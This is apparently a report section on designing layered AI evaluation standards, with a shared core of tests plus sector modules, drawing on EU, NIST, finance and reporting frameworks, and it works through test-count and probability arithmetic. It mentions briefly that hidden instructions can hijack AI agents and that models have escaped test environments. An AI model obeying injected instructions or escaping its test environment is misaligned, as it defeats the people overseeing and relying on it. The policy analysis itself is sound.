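There can be good reasons to split a product into parts. EU guidance on medical software lets a manufacturer separate the parts with a medical purpose from those without one, so that a hospital's billing page doesn't need clinical evidence. The manufacturer has to define the boundaries. In the discharge note product, splitting would let the regulator focus on the software that checks doses.

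The AI Act has no specific rule on splitting a system into separate tools, but regulators can use its general definitions. If a company sells three tools as a package for loan officers, its own marketing is evidence that the package has a single purpose. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some open-source tools. These provisions work less well when three unrelated companies sell the parts and the bank connects them itself. The bank may then be the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

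## A common core with sector modules

A layered standard combines a common core with sector modules, so that providers and deployers can each test what they are best placed to test. Several recent proposals follow this design, but they differ on what belongs in each layer.

### What goes in each layer

For the technical standards that support the AI Act, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that general ("horizontal") standards set the methods and evidence, while sector profiles set the thresholds. Once the EU cites one of these standards in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the law.

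A general standard can require a provider to measure errors, but no single error rate is acceptable for every use. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose patients. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want general standards to include "hooks" where a profile can set its own targets. For example, a general standard on robustness could describe how to test a model on unfamiliar data. A clinical profile for triage would use those tests and set minimums for sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A rail profile would use the same tests but set quite different limits.

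The clinical profile would also state how common the illness is, because this affects what share of a model's alarms are false. Suppose a clinic uses a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. If 100 of them are ill, the model raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If only 10 are ill, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. In the second case, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and the staff may soon ignore them.

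*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) would support a larger role for the sector layer, because the right measure also depends on the use. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms in order to catch most thieves. A sector standard therefore has to specify which errors to count before it can set a limit on them. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), by contrast, uses standard assessment procedures as a common reference across domains.

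These positions conflict less than they seem to because they can apply to different parts of a test. Rules on how often to repeat the test and how to report uncertainty can be the same in every sector, but the questions and the pass mark often have to differ.

American finance has something close to a working example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a general framework for managing AI risk. In February 2026 the Treasury released a version for financial services, announced in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. The general framework has three levels of detail. The finance version adds a fourth, with concrete objectives for a bank's controls, sample designs and the evidence a bank should be able to show, according to the Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*. The institute represents financial companies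 and promotes the framework, so it is not a neutral judge. *AI in the Crosshairs*, a summary by the law firm Taft, counts 230 objectives. They concern how a bank manages its AI, and two banks could probably meet all of them while testing their AI loan advisers with different questions.

### Adding AI to company reports

Company reporting standards have hardly any AI requirements to divide into a common core and sector modules. Partnership on AI notes that none of the SASB, GRI or ESRS standards includes a topic on AI. A company that considers AI material has to define its own topic or fit the information under an existing one.

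Partnership on AI's July 2026 draft covers every sector and lets companies use whichever definition of materiality already applies to them. It addresses sector differences mainly through a question on "domain calibration", meaning how a company fits its metrics and targets to the fields where it uses AI. One hospital group might report the number of omitted medicines and another the share of notes that doctors corrected, and readers could not compare them. The draft therefore offers a common core but no sector modules, which may be unavoidable for now because AI metrics are at an early stage.

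*AI-Related Risk* (2023), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI by two authors who work with an AI governance company, had already proposed both layers. It called for general AI disclosures from all companies and additional ones for each industry, much as IFRS S1 works with the SASB Standards. Because general questions make little sense until the reader knows what a company does with AI, each company would begin with a statement of context, explaining whether it develops, buys or hosts AI, and whether it does so for its own use or for others.

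The answers would affect what the company has to disclose. A developer might explain which data it chose for training and why. A deployer might report where it uses AI and how it checks for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. The firm that buys a model and sells the hospital a note-drafting product would presumably disclose some of both. Companies that use AI only lightly could cover it in their ordinary sustainability disclosures.

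CIGI left open whether intensive AI developers should become a separate industry in SASB's classification. That would give providers their own list, but the list wouldn't cover what a hospital or a bank should report. CIGI also pointed out that a company's industry can be a poor guide to its AI risks. A manufacturer with AI-controlled robots may also use AI to screen job applications, which raises the same fairness questions as it would in a bank.

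Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating ESG and AI*, went further towards actual sector lists. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked with the fund manager Alphinity to analyse 27 uses of AI, three in each of nine sectors. In interviews with 28 companies, they had found that companies in the same industry used AI in similar ways, which supports starting with the industry and then looking at the company. They gave each use a score:

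materiality = w₁ × regulatory risk + w₂ × impact + w₃ × scope

Regulatory risk follows categories adapted from the EU's AI Act. Impact depends on how many of nine environmental and social topics the AI use affects. Scope is wider if the risk could spread across the economy rather than stay within one industry. Lee and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and let investors override the result.

Five of the nine sectors had at least one highly material use. Energy had two, and telecommunications ranked lowest. Eight uses had economy-wide scope, including credit scoring and clinical care.

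The impact score is a poor guide for a safety standard because it counts topics without measuring severity. A use that slightly affects eight topics scores higher than one that could kill patients but affects only health and safety. Benefits also count as much as harms, which suits investors looking for opportunities. Only two investors took part in the ratings, so another pair might well have ranked the sectors differently.

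### Counting the tests

A common core with sector modules can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose there are 20 risks and 10 sectors. Testing for every risk in every sector takes 20 × 10 = 200 tests. If six of the risks are shared across deployments, the provider can test for each of them once. If each sector module then covers four of the remaining risks, the total is 6 + (10 × 4) = 46 tests.

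| | Combinations of risk and sector | Tests run | Combinations without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six core risks | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Fourteen other risks | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 46 | 100 |

The layered standard saves 154 tests. Of these, 54 would have been repeats, because one result for each core risk applies to all ten sectors. The other 100 would have produced new information. If five of those 100 combinations of risk and sector have a serious problem, testing under the standard will not find it in any of them.

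If one of the six core risks varies by sector, some sectors will rely on a figure that is wrong for them. Moving that risk into every module would raise the total only from 46 to 5 + (10 × 5) = 55. When it is unclear whether a risk is shared, it is therefore safer to put it in the modules.

Random spot checks would reduce the other danger. A regulator could pick ten of the 100 untested combinations each year, which would bring the total to 56. If five of the 100 have a serious problem, the ten checks have about a 42% chance of including at least one of them. That isn't very reassuring for a single year, but a provider could no longer be sure that these combinations would go unchecked.

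The count doesn't reflect differences in cost between tests, and one trial with real patients may well cost more than the whole core. Updates also multiply the number of tests. Repeating every test for each of the ten releases behind "deepseek-chat" would take 460 tests with layers and 2,000 without.

Neither the common core nor the sector modules cover collective risks, such as every bank refusing the same applicant. The Cyber Risk Institute warns that a failure in one widely used model could spread across the financial sector at once, and wants regulators to treat this as a shared problem as well as a matter between each firm and its supplier. An organization that can observe many deployments, such as a central bank, would have to test for these risks.

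### Who writes the modules

More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the American finance framework, which is officially described as "industry-led". They know which records a bank keeps and which controls work in practice, but they will also have to follow the framework. The official description mentions government agencies as contributors, but no borrowers. SASB's working groups raised a similar concern.

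NIST itself is writing a module for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note, invites operators, researchers and others to contribute examples and point out gaps. As a public agency, NIST has less to gain from a weak module than the operators do, but it will depend on what they choose to disclose.

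Dividing the work also creates gaps. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a sector's authority and the digital technology authority may each assume the other is checking. They recommend closer cooperation and training each authority in the other's field. Naming one authority for each test in the standard would also help.

Modules can be organized by type of AI system instead of by industry. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five modules of security controls that NIST is developing, which cover AI assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. (A September 2026 U.S. executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) A bank and a software company using the same coding agent would apply the same module.

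This makes sense for security, because hidden instructions can hijack an agent in much the same way in any industry. It works less well for lending, where the law and the harm are specific to the sector. A standard could offer both kinds of module and let each deployment combine the ones it needs, though this would make the rulebook more complicated.

Organisations can also write their own tests. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for this, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), because requirements and methods vary widely between applications. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says that an organisation follows four stages to build an evaluation around its own objectives. The method is useful for a deployment that no module covers, but it would be a poor replacement for modules, because two hospitals with their own tests couldn't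 compare results, and either could choose tests it expected to pass.

### What evidence puts a topic on the list

SASB selects topics by their financial effects and investor interest. An AI module needs a different basis for selecting risks, and the obvious one is a record of incidents. If several hospitals have reported invented doses in discharge notes, few people will dispute that the clinical module should cover this error.

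Incident records over-represent harms that someone notices and traces to the AI. A programmer notices deleted files within the hour, but a refused loan applicant seldom learns that the bank accepted someone with the same finances and a different name. A list of risks based only on incidents would therefore cover a software company's problems better than a bank's. Regulators can correct for this by looking for hidden harm, for example with paired loan applications.

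Severity is a reason to include even unlikely risks that have no record, in keeping with *Basic v. Levinson*. Since anyone can imagine a catastrophe, a reasonable limit would be to ask for a test showing that models can perform, or are close to performing, a dangerous step.

Where data are scarce, standard-setters can ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method over three rounds, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional measures against AI risks.

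Across most risks, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. If standard-setters began with the sectors where they expected the most harm, as GRI did, they would write the module for banks before the one for hospitals.

The survey is more useful for ranking risks than for excluding them. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. All 24 stayed above 5% even in a scenario with practical countermeasures, so a 5% threshold would exclude none of them.

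The definition of catastrophe is also broad, covering more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. CIGI mentions that Google lost about that much market value in a single day in 2023, after its chatbot made a factual error. It is unclear whether the experts would have counted such a fall as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies.

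Asking companies instead of experts would probably produce a worse list. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, companies consistently named data privacy and cybersecurity as the most material issues and did not raise human rights as a concern. About a third of the companies invited declined to take part, some because they made little use of AI and others because they thought the subject was sensitive for the market.

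A workable rule might combine these kinds of evidence. A topic would enter a sector module after documented incidents in that sector, or after a realistic test revealed the harm. It would enter the core if experts considered it severe, tests showed that models had the relevant ability, and the results hardly varied between deployments. To keep the lists from continually growing, every topic would lapse after a few years unless someone renewed the evidence for it.

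### What the provider hands over

The core tests help a hospital only if the results reach it, usually through the firm that built the note-drafting product. Bisconti and Galisai propose a standard file of evidence in which each claim refers to a test report. Providers would also state which functions they had tested and which interactions they hadn't, and supply a packaged test environment so that others could rerun the tests.

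For a hospital, the statement of what nobody has tested may be the most valuable of these documents. A blank in an ordinary report could mean that a test went well, went badly or never took place. If the statement shows that nobody has tested the product on children's records, the hospital knows to start its own testing there.

The Cyber Risk Institute recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, software and data sources inside a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a shared model, a bank with such lists can see which of its products use that model. The lists would have to identify exact versions, and few providers make this easy.

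Deployers also have to tell providers what they need. Sheh and Stanley want the infrastructure profile to help operators express their requirements in terms that developers can act on. A large hospital group could require by contract that the product omit a medicine from no more than one note in 1,000. A village clinic lacks the bargaining power to do this, but a sector module could set the requirement for every clinic.

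The hospital may later change how it uses the product, for example by moving it from adult wards to the children's ward, where the right dose often depends on weight. Repeating every test after each small change would be too expensive, so Bisconti and Galisai propose monitoring some properties continuously and testing others periodically. They call for a formal reassessment only when a change affects the product's purpose, its risks or the range in which it performs as claimed.

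They want the provider to write down in advance which changes require new tests, because once a product is in daily use, everyone involved has a reason to decide that nothing much has changed. For example, the rule could require repeating the core tests for a new model version, running the clinical module for a new group of patients, and doing both if the product is allowed to write prescriptions.

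In the American finance framework, duties grow as a bank uses more AI. A bank at the first of four stages has 21 objectives to meet, and the later stages have 126, 193 and 230, according to Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. This spares small banks a lot of work. But the number of objectives rises sixfold between the first stage and the second, so a bank near the boundary has a reason to keep describing its AI as an experiment.

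Some uses will have no module, such as marking school homework with a coding tool. A sensible default would be to give the school the core results and require it to run a simple test of its own and register the use. Once a few hundred schools had registered this use, the standard-setter would know that it needed a module for marking.

### Different documents for different readers

The same results can go into several documents, and Partnership on AI has assessed which groups use each one. It rates a document "primary" for a group that uses it widely, "relevant" for a group that often uses it, and "limited" for a group in which some members may use it.

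| Document | Investors | Civil society and workers | Regulators | Business customers and developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited |
| ESRS sustainability statements | Primary | Primary | Primary | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary |

Model and system cards describe how an AI system works, what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A hospital choosing a product is a business customer, so a clinical module would help it most by adding results to these cards. If the results appeared in the provider's sustainability statement instead, they would probably reach investors and campaigners but not the hospital's buyers.

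These ratings are Partnership on AI's general impressions, not survey results. They also have no column for patients or borrowers, who would have to rely on regulators, campaigners or the hospital to read the documents for them.

### Where the comparison with sustainability breaks down

SASB could assign most companies to one main industry, but a single general-purpose model serves nearly every industry. Attaching the modules to deployments instead of providers solves much of this problem, because a hospital knows what it uses the model for. General chatbots remain difficult because people use them directly for medical, financial and legal questions, which makes the provider the deployer as well. The provider could apply the modules for the most common kinds of question, which it can identify from its own records.

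SASB wrote its standards for investors, who are usually not the people AI harms. Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their experts judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers, governments and standards bodies the most responsible. CIGI's proposal covers only financial materiality, so it would miss many harms to people who own no shares. GRI's focus on impact is a better model for AI. But disclosure works for investors partly because they can sell their shares. A patient in an ambulance can't compare model cards, so someone with the power to reject the product has to read the evaluation results for them.

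Standards also develop slowly. SASB's took six years of research, while AI models change within months. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a shared repository of tests and good practice, to which providers can propose new methods at any time. This would keep the tests current, but providers would have an interest in proposing tests their products do well on, and each new test would make results harder to compare with earlier ones. An independent reviewer could decide which tests to accept and keep each old test in use alongside its replacement for a while.

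Thresholds may go out of date more slowly than tests. A hospital's tolerance for wrong doses doesn't change because a provider releases a new model. A module that limits omitted medicines per 1,000 notes could stay in force for years, while the core's methods for finding dangerous abilities would need constant revision.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest problem, because they leave no record to check a list against. The test of SASB's topics against share returns used more than 20 years of data. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of ten years passing without one. A decade without a disaster would therefore provide little evidence about whether the topic belonged on the list.

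AI has one advantage over mining, because evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses them, whereas nobody could test how a particular mine would collapse. Near misses, such as models escaping from test environments, also provide some evidence.

Expert forecasts can also be checked as a group. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 and the other six at least 5%, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 2.1. If the risks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be at most 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%. But they aren't independent, one disaster could count under several headings, and governments may take measures that the experts assumed they wouldn't. Five years without a catastrophe would suggest that the experts had been too pessimistic overall, but it wouldn't show which of the 24 risks to drop.
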